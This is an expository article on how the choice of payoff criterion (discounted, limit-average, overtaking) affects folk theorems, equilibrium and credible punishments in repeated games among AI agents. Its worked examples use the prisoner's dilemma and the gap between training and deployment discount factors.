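# How the payoff criterion shapes cooperation guarantees among interacting AI agents

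## Repeated games and three ways to score endless play

A repeated game models agents who face the same decision together many times and can see what the others did in earlier rounds. Economists and political theorists use such models to explain how firms keep prices high without a contract, or how states keep agreements that no court enforces. In these models, an agent that cheats today can expect worse treatment tomorrow. The same reasoning applies to AI agents that trade, bargain or share resources over many encounters, since it does not require the agents to be human. How strongly the prospect of worse treatment deters an agent depends on how it weighs a gain now against losses spread over an endless future. There are several ways to weigh them, and they sometimes give different answers.

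### The stage game

The stage game is the game that the agents play in each round. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each pair of payoffs below lists agent 1's payoff first.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

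An agent gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other agent does. It gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two agents who meet only once therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

Repetition cannot push a well-playing agent below a certain floor. An agent's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the other agents can hold it when it replies as well as possible:

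minmax payoff of agent i = min (over the others' actions) of max (over i's own actions) of i's payoff

In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 2's harshest punishment is to defect. Agent 1's best reply is to defect too, so its minmax payoff is 1. In other games, the minmax payoff can depend on which punishments are allowed. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, allow only deterministic ones, while Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, let the punishers randomise, which often lowers the minmax payoff. Suppose an agent wins 1 for matching the side of a coin that its opponent has chosen, and loses 1 otherwise. An opponent with a fixed choice cannot hold the agent below 1, but an opponent who flips the coin holds it to an average of 0. In the prisoner's dilemma the two definitions agree, because defecting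 is the best reply to any mixture and never yields less than 1.

The agents' average payoffs also have an upper limit. Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of stage-game outcomes yields them on average, and in the prisoner's dilemma they fill the four-sided figure with corners (3, 3), (5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5). For example, taking turns at exploiting each other gives both agents 2.5. A feasible pair of payoffs is individually rational if it gives each agent at least its minmax payoff, and strictly so if each gets more. Agent 1 can average at most 13/3 (about 4.33) in an individually rational pair. It does so through a three-round cycle with one round of mutual cooperation and two in which it defects while agent 2 cooperates, which gives agent 2 exactly its minmax payoff of 1.

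### Strategies, and the streams they produce

A strategy in the repeated game assigns an action to every finite history of play, including histories the strategy would never produce. After ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma there are more than a million possible histories (4 to the power 10), so listing an action for each one is impractical. Osborne and Rubinstein instead describe strategies as machines. A machine has a set of states, a starting state, an action for each state, and a rule for moving to a new state after each outcome. The "grim" strategy needs only two states, one in which it cooperates as long as both agents have always cooperated, and one in which it defects forever after either agent has defected.

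Once started, two machines generate an endless stream of payoffs for each agent. In one of the textbook's examples, agent 1 cooperates but answers a defection with three rounds of defection before it cooperates again. Agent 2 starts by cooperating, switches to defection once it sees agent 1 cooperate, and returns to cooperation only after agent 1 defects. Both agents cooperate in the first round, agent 2 alone defects in the second, both defect in the third, and agent 1 alone defects in the fourth and fifth. The cycle then repeats. With the payoffs above, agent 1 receives 3, 0, 1, 5, 5 in each cycle, and agent 2 receives 3, 5, 1, 0, 0.

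Which of them does better depends on how one scores the streams.

### The three criteria

Let u₀, u₁, u₂, … be one agent's payoffs, with rounds counted from 0.

The discounted criterion uses a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's:

discounted score = (1 − δ) × (u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

One can also read δ as the probability that play continues after each round, so at δ = 0.9 play lasts ten rounds on average. The factor in front, 1 − δ, is there for convenience. As Modica (2025) points out in *Notes for Repeated Games*, the weights add up to 1/(1 − δ), so multiplying by 1 − δ divides by their total, and a constant stream of 3s scores 3.

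The limit-average criterion, which many authors call the limit of means, looks only at the long run:

limit-average score = lim inf, as T grows, of (u₀ + u₁ + … + u_{T−1}) / T

The "lim inf", or lower limit, of the averages is their ordinary limit if they converge. Otherwise, it is the lowest level they keep returning to.

The overtaking criterion gives no score at all. It only compares. A stream v is better than a stream w if there is some fixed ε > 0 such that

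(v₀ − w₀) + (v₁ − w₁) + … + (v_T − w_T) > ε for every T from some round onward

In other words, the running total of v eventually gets ahead and stays ahead by more than a fixed amount.

For the two machines above, the limit averages are 2.8 for agent 1 and 1.8 for agent 2. At δ = 0.9 the discounted scores are closer, at 2.62 and 2.03, and at δ = 0.5 the order flips, with 2.16 for agent 1 and 2.97 for agent 2. Agent 2, the opportunist, gains from discounting because its good rounds come early. Agent 1's running total stays ahead from the ninth round on, so its stream overtakes agent 2's.

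Discounting also complicates the feasible set, because agents with different discount factors can reach payoffs outside it, as Osborne and Rubinstein note in an exercise. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose agent 1 has δ = 0.5 and agent 2 has δ = 0.99. Agent 1 exploits agent 2 for three rounds, and agent 2 exploits agent 1 from then on. Agent 1 scores about 4.4 and agent 2 about 4.9, although no single round yields the pair more than 6 in total. This is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 would deviate after the first three rounds. Results about "feasible" payoffs under discounting usually assume a common δ.

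### Where the criteria disagree

Small streams bring out the differences best. The first three comparisons below are Osborne and Rubinstein's; the last uses payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma.

| Comparison | Discounted | Limit-average | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0, 0, …) against all zeros | (1, −1, 0, …) better for every δ | tie | tie |
| (−1, 2, 0, 0, …) against all zeros | (−1, 2, 0, …) better if δ > 1/2 | tie | (−1, 2, 0, …) better |
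| 1 now and then nothing, against M zeros and then 1 forever | 1 now is better if M is large | 1 forever better | 1 forever better |
| (5, 0, 5, 0, …) against (3, 5, 0, 5, 0, …) | (5, 0, 5, …) better if δ < 2/3 | tie | no ranking |

In the top row, a gain of 1 comes one round before an equal loss, so only the timing differs. The discounted score is (1 − δ)², which is tiny for a patient agent but always positive. The overtaking score does not depend on the timing, since the running total returns to zero and stays there. It does count the net gain of 1 in the second row, where the running total falls to −1, then rises to 1 and stays there. The limit average is unaffected by that gain, or by any other change confined to finitely many rounds.

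The comparison with the delayed stream matters most for threats. An agent who discounts prefers the single payoff now to a stream delayed by M rounds whenever δ^M < 1 − δ. At δ = 0.9 a delay of 22 rounds is enough, and at δ = 0.99 it takes 459. Under the other two criteria, no delay makes an agent prefer the single payoff, so a punishment that starts in a million rounds matters as much in the long run as one that starts next round.

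The running average of a stream of payoffs need not settle. *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018), a paper on weighing the welfare of successive generations, gives a stream of zeros and ones in which entry t (counted from 1) is 0 whenever t lies between k! and 2k! − 1 for some whole number k, and 1 otherwise. Each block of zeros is about as long as everything before it, and a far longer block of ones follows. If two agents defect together in the zero blocks and cooperate in the rest, their average payoff is 2.57 after 719 rounds and 1.79 after 1,439, and it keeps swinging forever, with low points that approach 2 and high points that approach 3.

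The ranking of such a stream, whose average keeps swinging, depends on the version of the limit-average criterion. Compare it with a regular cycle of three rounds of mutual cooperation and two of mutual defection, which averages 2.2. If each stream is scored by the lower limit of its own average, the cycle ranks higher, 2.2 to 2. Osborne and Rubinstein instead use the lower limit of the average *difference* between two streams, which ranks neither above the other, a possibility the lecture notes *Repeated Games* also mention. Discounting with δ close enough to 1 favours the swinging stream, whose discounted score moves between 2.5 and 3 as δ approaches 1, by Jonsson and Voorneveld's figures. The textbook's remark that a strict limit-average preference carries over to discounting for some δ close to 1 therefore holds only for the difference version. The two versions agree when the averages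 settle, as they do whenever finite machines play each other.

The bottom row of the table shows two payoff streams that overtaking cannot rank. In one, the agent alternates between exploiting and being exploited. In the other, it does the same after one round of mutual cooperation. The running difference between the streams alternates between +2 and −3, so neither stays ahead. The streams are not tied, because a slight improvement to one would break a tie but still leaves these two unranked. Jonsson and Voorneveld discuss the pair (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (c, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), where the running difference alternates between 1 − c and −c. Overtaking fails to rank this pair for every c strictly between 0 and 1.

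Suppose a ranking of endless payoff sequences must respond to an improvement in any single round and stay the same when the payoffs of two rounds are swapped. Jonsson and Voorneveld report that every transitive ranking of this kind that can be explicitly described leaves some pairs unranked. Complete rankings exist, but the proof needs the axiom of choice. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) meets the same obstacle when it assigns endless sums values among the hyperreals, a number system with many distinct infinite quantities. The sign of a sum such as 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … depends on a choice that nobody can fully specify. Discounting avoids the problem by giving up indifference to swaps, while the limit-average score gives up sensitivity to single rounds.

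### Equilibrium

A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no single agent can get a strictly higher-ranked payoff stream by switching to another strategy. The definition therefore depends on the criterion used to rank streams. Under overtaking, the wording also matters because a deviation may lead to a stream that is neither better than, worse than, nor tied with the original. Such a deviation does not break the equilibrium under this definition, but it would if each agent had to do *at least as well* by complying as by deviating.

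A Nash equilibrium can rest on threats that no agent would want to carry out. Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates until the *other* one defects, and then defects forever. For patient agents this is a Nash equilibrium, since a defection brings 5 once and at most 1 per round afterwards. If agent 1 does defect once, it returns to cooperating under its strategy, because agent 2 has not yet defected. Agent 2 then gets 5 once and 1 forever after if it carries out the threat, but 3 forever if it keeps cooperating. A patient agent would keep cooperating, and agent 1 can predict this.

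A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes this because its strategies must form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those that would never occur if the agents followed them. The grim strategy meets this requirement when agents are patient, because a defection by *either* agent makes both defect permanently, and defecting is the best reply to an agent who will defect whatever happens.

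### What a folk theorem guarantees

The central results about repeated games are the folk theorems, so named because game theorists knew the original one long before anyone published it. Under a folk theorem, nearly every feasible and individually rational payoff combination can arise in some equilibrium of the repeated game if the agents are patient enough or do not discount at all. The conditions vary with the payoff criterion and the equilibrium concept. For example, Fudenberg and Maskin note that the limit average supports more outcomes than overtaking, because under the limit average an agent has no reason to deviate unless it gains in infinitely many rounds.

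It is easy to read more into such a theorem than it contains. Claims about cooperation among agents come in three kinds:

- An existence guarantee says that some equilibrium is cooperative.
- A lower-bound guarantee says that every equilibrium gives an agent at least a stated payoff.
- An attainment guarantee says that given agents will actually reach such play.

A folk theorem is an existence guarantee. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026), a paper on populations that take guidance from AI, includes a "Folk Theorem for LLMs" (large language models) under discounting. For any feasible and strictly individually rational payoffs, there exists a set of strategies that yields payoffs arbitrarily close to them, and no model can gain more than a small amount by deviating from those strategies once the discount factor δ is large enough. The theorem does not establish which strategies a deployed model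 will follow.

The same existence claim covers unequal and uncooperative outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma it covers payoffs of 3 each, and also 4.2 for agent 1 and 1.2 for agent 2, from a cycle of two rounds of mutual cooperation and three in which agent 1 exploits agent 2. Mutual defection forever is an equilibrium too, for any δ and under all three criteria. As Modica shows, if the others repeat a stage-game equilibrium whatever happens, an agent's choice today does not affect their later play, so it may as well play its best reply today. Osborne and Rubinstein conclude that the set of equilibrium outcomes is so large that equilibrium "lacks predictive power", and they value the theory more for the stable norms it uncovers than for showing that cooperative equilibria exist.

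Under every criterion, each agent gets at least its minmax payoff in any Nash equilibrium, since it could otherwise do better by switching to the best reply in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma this lower bound is 1, which is what each agent gets in the equilibrium where both always defect, so no higher bound holds without further assumptions.

Showing that agents will reach a particular equilibrium requires a separate argument about how they come to choose their strategies. Suppose one agent follows the grim strategy and the other always defects. When the agents are patient, each strategy is part of some subgame-perfect equilibrium, but the two strategies belong to different equilibria. The grim agent gets 0 and the defector gets 5 in the first round, and both get 1 in every later round.

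## Choosing the criterion that fits the agents

A criterion fits a system if it weights payoffs by how much they matter in that system. Bargaining agents whose exchange may end after any offer should give less weight to late payoffs, because those payoffs may never arrive. An agent whose owner wants a steady yield over years does not have this reason to discount late payoffs. Confusion usually starts with the discount factor δ, because people use the name for three different quantities.

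### Three things called a discount factor

A *time preference* belongs to the agent or its owner. An owner who is indifferent between 1 now and 1 + ρ a round later values the next round's payoff at 1/(1 + ρ) of this round's. A *continuation probability* belongs to the interaction: if each round turns out to be the last with probability ω, the next payoff arrives with probability 1 − ω. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, combines the two:

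δ = (1 − ω) / (1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.01 and ω = 0.6, δ is about 0.396, and nearly all of the discounting comes from the risk that play ends.

The evidence for the two quantities comes from different places. Logs of past interactions reveal ω, while ρ depends on what the owner wants. The ending probability can also drift. Rasmusen points out that variation does no harm as long as the highest values of ρ and ω stay small enough. But if the ending probability climbs towards one, as mortality does with age, the folk theorem no longer applies, even if the probability never reaches one. (A last round that the agents know in advance is a different case again.)

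The *training discount*, usually written γ, is a setting in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Ideally the task would determine γ, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, but engineers often lower it to stabilise learning, even when the objective contains no discounting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which trained a network to adjust a search algorithm's settings, found that higher values helped with long horizons but made learning less stable. According to *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021), the most common value in a popular set of simulated robot-control tasks is 0.99. Such a value may reflect habit or convenience, so it isn't by itself evidence of how long deployed agents will interact.

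Researchers also judge agents by a different standard from the one used in training. On a well-known Atari benchmark, they train with a discount factor γ below 1 but report undiscounted total rewards. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, recommends that papers state the discount factors used for both training and evaluation, and a cooperation guarantee needs to state them too.

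### Training at 0.99, deploying at 0.4

Suppose engineers train agents on the prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.99, in simulated interactions that never end, and the agents settle on the grim strategy. In deployment each interaction continues after a round with probability 0.4, so 60% of interactions last one round and the average is 1.67 rounds. An agent facing a grim partner can expect these totals:

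| | Training (0.99) | Deployment (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 5.00 |
| Always defect | 104 | 5.67 |

The two rows are equal at a factor of 1/2, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) calculates for this same game in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* Grim play by both agents is therefore an equilibrium in training, by a wide margin, but not in deployment.

This failure is easy to miss because a test that pairs the trained agent with a copy of itself will show perfect cooperation. The two copies have fixed strategies, so they still cooperate in deployment. But a partner whose owner has tuned it on real interactions defects at once, which lowers the grim agent's expected total from 5 to 0.67.

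Garrido-Merchán concludes that the discount factor in the configuration file determines whether cooperation is an equilibrium. This is true of the game that the learning algorithm optimises. In deployment, whether cooperation is an equilibrium depends on the continuation probability and the owners' time preferences, which editing the file does not change.

One remedy is to make the simulated interactions end as often as the real ones. The effective discount factor is then γ times the continuation probability, so γ = 0.99 with a continuation probability of 0.4 gives 0.396. Engineers who do this should not also lower γ to match the continuation probability. If real interactions continue with probability 0.7, grim cooperation is an equilibrium. But setting γ = 0.7 in a simulator that also ends interactions 30% of the time gives an effective discount factor of 0.49, just below the threshold,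 so the agents train in a game where grim cooperation is not an equilibrium.

### Why fast agents look patient

A discount factor applies to one round, so it depends on how long a round takes. If payoffs lose value at a rate r per unit of time, and agents move every Δ units, then

δ = exp(−rΔ)

Here r includes both the owner's impatience and the rate at which interactions end. Sugaya's *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs* (2015) uses 1/(1 + rΔ) instead, which is almost the same when rounds are short.

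Take a relationship that lasts an hour on average and may break off at any moment, so that r = 1 per hour, and ignore time preference. Against a grim partner, constant cooperation scores 3 per round and constant defection scores 5 − 4δ:

| Time between moves | δ | Score from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.368 | 3.53 |
| 30 minutes | 0.607 | 2.57 |
| 1 minute | 0.983 | 1.07 |
| 1 second | 0.9997 | 1.001 |

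Cooperation becomes an equilibrium once the agents move at least every 42 minutes or so (ln 2 hours), even though their preferences stay the same. A cheat collects the high payoff only until its partner's next move, so faster moves shorten that period.

The conversion holds only if the risk of ending accumulates with clock time. If instead each completed deal has a 60% chance of being the last, δ stays at 0.4 however quickly the agents complete them. Speed also has a drawback when signals are noisy, because a shorter round gives less evidence of what the other agent did.

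### What each criterion gives up

Discounting is the easiest criterion to work with. It gives every bounded payoff stream a number, and for a single agent in a finite environment, an optimal policy always exists and efficient algorithms can find it. However, its conclusions depend on a threshold. If an operator can only place the continuation probability between 0.45 and 0.55, the grim guarantee may or may not hold. Even a small discount rate also takes away much of the value of distant payoffs. In a standard example repeated in Nakamura (2025), *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, a discount of 1% per period leaves a payoff 100 periods away with about 37% of its value.

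The limit average has no threshold, and it suits agents that move so often that δ is far above any threshold that matters. But it ignores any finite loss, even a loss of a million in the first thousand rounds. Rasmusen proves a related result for discounting. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, if δ is close enough to 1, any finite sequence of actions can open some subgame-perfect equilibrium. For example, one agent could exploit the other for the first thousand rounds, holding it below its minmax payoff. An observer of a deployment sees only finitely many rounds, so a guarantee about the long-run average alone does not rule out any behavior they could observe.

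Overtaking counts finite losses without favouring early rounds, but it cannot rank some pairs of payoff streams, which may leave an agent with no best choice. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) builds a small decision problem from one such pair, (2, 0, 2, 0, …) and (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …), where c is strictly between 0 and 2. Neither choice is at least as good as the other, so neither is optimal. Both are optimal under a looser definition, which requires only that no other choice overtakes the one made.

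Overtaking also gives a learning algorithm no number to maximise, because no formula can number every payoff stream so that better streams get higher numbers. Suppose such a formula existed. For every real number a, the stream (a + 1, a, a, …) beats (a, a, a, …), so there is a gap between their numbers. Gaps for different values of a cannot overlap, because a constant stream with any payoff higher than a beats both streams. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more real numbers than fractions, so the formula cannot exist.

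A variant called *average overtaking* avoids the problem of missing optima. It compares streams by the long-run average of the difference between their running totals. In Jonsson's example this average is 1 − c, so the first stream is better if c is below 1. For the prisoner's dilemma streams that overtaking cannot rank, (5, 0, 5, 0, …) and (3, 5, 0, 5, 0, …), the average is −0.5, so the second is better, as it is under discounting for patient agents. In a decision problem with finitely many states and actions, a policy that is optimal in this sense always exists, and the optimal policies are the same as those found by comparing discounted totals in the limit as δ approaches 1.

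For most deployed agents, discounting with a measured continuation probability is the natural starting point because their interactions end. The limit average is a convenient approximation for very patient agents, provided someone checks separately that they can tolerate the early losses. Average overtaking makes sense when the owner cares about totals and has no horizon in mind. The criteria also differ in what agents can learn from finite data, which may weigh against an otherwise suitable criterion.

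### The axiomatic arguments

Another way to defend a criterion is to derive it from simple conditions on preferences, but some of these conditions conflict. Peter Diamond proved in 1965, as Nakamura recounts, that no complete and continuous ranking of endless streams can both respond to every improvement and treat all rounds alike. (A ranking is continuous if it still holds in the limit when payoffs change by ever smaller amounts.) Overtaking responds to every improvement and treats all rounds alike, but it is neither complete nor continuous. Continuity fails because a constant positive payoff in every round, however small, beats a single payoff of 1, while zero in every round loses to it.

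Brock (1970), in *An Axiomatic Basis for the Ramsey-Weizsacker Overtaking Criterion*, starts with finite streams. Brock assumes that the agent can rank any two streams of the same finite length, that its ranking is continuous, and that rounds in which two streams agree do not affect how it ranks them. Under mild further conditions, the agent then ranks these streams by adding up the utilities of their rounds. A consistency condition extends the ranking to infinite streams, so that one is better than another if its first T rounds are better for every large enough T.

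This is a good argument for agents that will stop at some unknown, distant date, since it compares payoffs only over finite stretches. It does not establish that all rounds count equally, because each round may have its own utility function, and running totals of discounted payoffs therefore also meet the conditions. To get equal weights, we must also assume that swapping the payoffs of two rounds changes nothing.

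Marinacci (1998) makes the main argument for the limit average in *An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance*. Time invariance means that payoffs in any finite set of rounds do not matter. Complete patience means that all rounds have equal weight. To define it, Marinacci considers only rearrangements of the rounds that preserve how often each payoff occurs in the long run. If every rearrangement had to leave the ranking of payoff sequences unchanged, an agent would be indifferent between a good payoff in every second round and the same payoff in every fourth.

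Together with some standard and technical conditions, these axioms yield the long-run average wherever it exists. Where it does not exist, they lead to the Polya Index, which is the lowest level to which the average over the most recent small fraction of rounds keeps returning. For example, if the payoffs are two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before, the lower limit of the running average is 1/3. The Polya Index is 0, because each block of zeros fills about half of all the rounds up to its end. Marinacci could not find an extra axiom that singles out the lower limit, although it is the usual choice. Anyone stating a guarantee for arbitrary strategies, and not only finite machines, therefore has to specify which score it uses.

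Critics of the limit average object to exactly what time invariance assumes, so the derivation will not persuade anyone who cares about finite losses. Nakamura's axioms start from a milder condition, that one stream must rank above another if it is better in every round by at least some fixed amount. Improvements that are smaller or occur in fewer rounds need not count. A ranking can then still be complete and continuous. Their motive is fairness between generations, which carries over poorly to AI agents because the rounds of an agent's interaction usually benefit the same owner, who may reasonably prefer some rounds to others.

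### Agents with different discount factors

So far the agents have shared one discount factor. If the interaction always ends for both at once, they share the continuation probability, but their time preferences can still differ, for example when only one of them has an urgent task.

Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, show that such agents can typically reach payoffs outside the stage game's feasible set by trading payoffs over time, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma example. Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, use a simple example. Two agents must coordinate on one of two outcomes. One outcome pays agent 1 6 and agent 2 1, the other reverses these payoffs, and a failure to coordinate pays both 0. Agent 1 has δ = 0.3 and agent 2 has δ = 0.9. Let agent 1 receive the 6 for the first k rounds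 and agent 2 receive it forever after:

| k | Agent 1: 6 − 5 × 0.3^k | Agent 2: 1 + 5 × 0.9^k | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 5.50 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 5.05 | 10.60 |
| 3 | 5.87 | 4.65 | 10.51 |

No outcome of the stage game gives the pair more than 7. The sum peaks at k = 2 because the agents weight the rounds differently. Agent 1's weights are 0.7, 0.21 and 0.063 in the first three rounds, and agent 2's are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. From the third round on, the high payoff is worth more to agent 2.

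People find such trades in the laboratory. Agranov and colleagues induced these discount factors by giving each participant a separate continuation probability. In nearly all games, the impatient participant took the high payoff for the first two or three rounds and the patient one took it afterwards. The participants could chat before each game, which must have helped.

This trade needs no threats because both outcomes are equilibria of the stage game. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, an agent that has already had its good rounds may stop cooperating. Lehrer and Pauzner show that many trades cannot be equilibria however patient the agents are, even when each agent's total score is above its minmax payoff. The relevant condition, as Sugaya formulates it, is that from every round onward each agent's *remaining* stream is worth at least its minmax payoff. The plan in the earlier prisoner's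 dilemma example violates this condition because the impatient agent gets 0 per round after its three good rounds.

A less greedy plan works. Let the agents move every second, with payoffs losing value at a rate of 10 per hour for agent 1 and 1 per hour for agent 2. Agent 1 exploits agent 2 for eight minutes. From then on they repeat a cycle of three rounds in which agent 2 exploits agent 1 and two rounds of mutual cooperation, which averages 1.2 for agent 1 and 4.2 for agent 2. Their scores are approximately:

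agent 1: 5 × (1 − e^(−80/60)) + 1.2 × e^(−80/60) ≈ 4.0

agent 2: 4.2 × e^(−8/60) ≈ 3.7

Both agents do better than the 3 they would get from constant cooperation. If any departure from the plan leads to permanent mutual defection, neither agent gains by departing. Agent 1 has the weaker incentive to comply, but the rest of the plan is always worth at least 1.19 to it, and the most it can get by defecting is about 1.01.

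The two discount factors in this example are 0.9972 and 0.9997. Treating both as 1 and applying a folk theorem for equally patient agents would entirely miss the gains from trading over time. These gains remain when moves are faster, because both factors get closer to 1 but the ratio of the underlying discount rates stays at 10 to 1.

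## Building punishments that deter and that agents would carry out

A punishment keeps agents to an agreement if a deviator loses more from it than the deviation gains, and if the agents who have to impose it would do so. Deterrence alone is easy to arrange under all three criteria. Credibility is harder because punishing often lowers the punisher's own payoff, and each criterion treats that loss differently.

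### The grim threshold

Against a grim partner in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent scores 3 by cooperating and, as before, 5 − 4δ by defecting (5 once, then 1 per round). Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, that is, if

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2

The date of the defection makes no difference, since moving it to a later round multiplies the gain and the loss by the same power of δ. Modica derives the general rule for an agent that gets a constant payoff as long as everyone complies:

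δ ≥ (temptation − agreed payoff) / (temptation − punishment payoff)

If exploiting a cooperator paid 9 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 6/8. A harsher punishment lowers it.

The other two criteria have no such threshold. A defector's long-run average falls from 3 to 1. Its running total is 2 higher after the defection than if it had kept cooperating, but the lead disappears one round later, and the total then falls behind by 2 more in every round. Grim play is therefore an equilibrium under both criteria, however large the temptation is.

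### Payoffs exactly at the minmax

The limit average and overtaking criteria give different results for agreements that leave an agent with no more than its minmax payoff. An example is the earlier three-round cycle, in which agent 2 receives 3, 0, 0 and so averages exactly its minmax payoff of 1.

Suppose agent 2 defects in the first round and agent 1 then defects forever. Agent 2 receives 5, 1, 1, 1, … and still averages 1, so it gains nothing under the limit average and the cycle is an equilibrium. But its running total is always at least 2 higher than it would be in the cycle (the lead repeats 2, 3, 4), so under overtaking agent 2 defects.

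The folk theorem for the limit average therefore covers payoffs equal to the minmax, while the one for overtaking requires payoffs strictly above it. Some plans with payoffs equal to the minmax, such as permanent mutual defection, are still equilibria under overtaking, but only because they never require an agent to pass up an immediate gain. Discounting also requires payoffs strictly above the minmax, because the threshold in the formula above reaches 1 when the agreed payoff equals the punishment payoff.

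### Reaching a mixture of outcomes

Agents can get the average payoff of several outcomes by rotating through them, as in the earlier cycles. If they alternate between mutual cooperation and a round in which agent 1 exploits agent 2, agent 1 averages 4 and agent 2 averages 1.5. Discounted scores only approximate these values, and at δ = 0.9 they are 3.95 and 1.58 if the cooperative round comes first.

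A cycle also has to survive a test at each of its positions. With grim punishment, agent 2 has two chances to deviate:

- In the round where agent 1 exploits it, agent 2 can defect and get 1 instead of 0. It complies if 3δ/(1 + δ) ≥ 1, so if δ ≥ 1/2.
- In the cooperative round, it can take 5 just before its bad round. It complies if 3/(1 + δ) ≥ 5 − 4δ, so if δ is at least about 0.84.

Agent 1 has less reason to cheat, so about 0.37 is enough for it. The plan as a whole still needs 0.84, far above the 1/2 that constant cooperation needs.

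The agents can instead base their actions on a coin flip that both see before each round. They both cooperate on heads, and agent 1 exploits agent 2 on tails. The expected payoffs are exactly 4 and 1.5 for every δ, and agent 2's expected future payoff is the same in every round. Agent 2 gains most from deviating after heads, when it complies if 0.5δ ≥ 2(1 − δ), so the threshold for δ falls to 0.8.

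Fudenberg and Maskin assume such a public signal for convenience, but agents can do without it if they are patient enough. According to Sorin's (1992) survey, *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, n agents can reach every feasible payoff exactly if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 1/2 for two agents. For the sequence of play to be an equilibrium, the payoffs still to come must also stay close to the target at every point. Otherwise an agent could collect its good rounds and then stop cooperating.

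A public signal can also make punishment milder. In the setting that Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin study, agents can react to a deviation by switching to a punishment equilibrium with probability below 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, switching to permanent defection with probability (1 − δ)/δ, which is 1/9 when δ = 0.9, is enough to protect constant cooperation.

### A threat that nobody would carry out

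In the prisoner's dilemma, the punishment is an equilibrium of the stage game, so agents need no further incentive to carry it out. Adding an action X changes this. An agent that plays X gets −1 whatever the other agent does. Against X, a defector gets 0 and an agent playing any other action gets −1.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects | Agent 2 plays X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −1, −1 |
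| Agent 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 |
| Agent 1 plays X | −1, −1 | −1, 0 | −1, −1 |

Defecting is still the best reply to every action, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium of the stage game. But an agent can play X to limit its opponent's payoff to 0, which lowers each agent's minmax payoff from 1 to 0.

Suppose each agent threatens to answer a defection with X forever. A defector would get 5 once and 0 afterwards, so the threat deters defection if δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = 2/5. This is a Nash equilibrium and needs less patience than grim play, but it is not subgame perfect. After a defection, the punisher would get −1 in every round by playing X and could get 1 in every round by defecting, so it would give up the punishment under any of the three criteria.

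### Limit average: punish for a while, then return

The remedy for patient agents is to end the punishment. Aumann and Shapley (1994), in *Long-Term Competition*, a study of lasting rivalry between nations that had circulated since 1976, and Rubinstein (1994), in *Equilibrium in Supergames*, based on a master's thesis from the same period, found the same theorem independently. Under the limit average, every feasible and individually rational payoff can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The plan has three steps:

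1. The agents follow the agreed sequence of outcomes.
2. If one agent deviates, the others hold it to its minmax payoff until they have wiped out its gain.
3. Everyone returns to the agreed sequence.

In the game with X, a defector gains 2 in one round but loses 3 when it is punished with 0 instead of 3 in another. An agent that cheats at every opportunity receives 5, 0, 5, 0, …, which averages 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The punisher gets −1 in a round when it could have had 1, but a finite loss leaves its long-run average at 3, so in Sorin's words, "it does not harm to punish".

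One round of punishment is not enough if the agreed payoff is equal to the minmax or barely above it. Sorin's version adapts the length of the punishment. After a deviation in round n, the other agents punish the deviator until its average payoff is within 1/n of the agreed payoff. The average gain from repeated deviations therefore shrinks to zero in the limit.

The plan does not penalize agents that fail to punish. It is still an equilibrium because these agents gain nothing by failing, but they also lose nothing. Since they are indifferent, the guarantee fails as soon as an agent's owner cares at all about the finite losses from punishing.

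### Overtaking: punish those who do not punish

Under the overtaking criterion, even a one-time loss from punishing matters to the punisher. If agent 2 defects when it should play X, it gets 1 instead of −1, and if nothing else changes, its running total stays 2 higher forever than if it had punished. Agent 2 therefore skips the punishment, and agent 1, which can foresee this, can defect without being punished.

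*Equilibrium in supergames with the overtaking criterion* (Rubinstein, 1979) proves a folk theorem for this criterion. In the method described in the lecture notes *Repeated Games*, an agent that fails to punish becomes the next target. The others, including the original deviator, hold it to its minmax payoff long enough to make the failure unprofitable. Any agent that fails to join this punishment becomes the target in turn, and so on without end.

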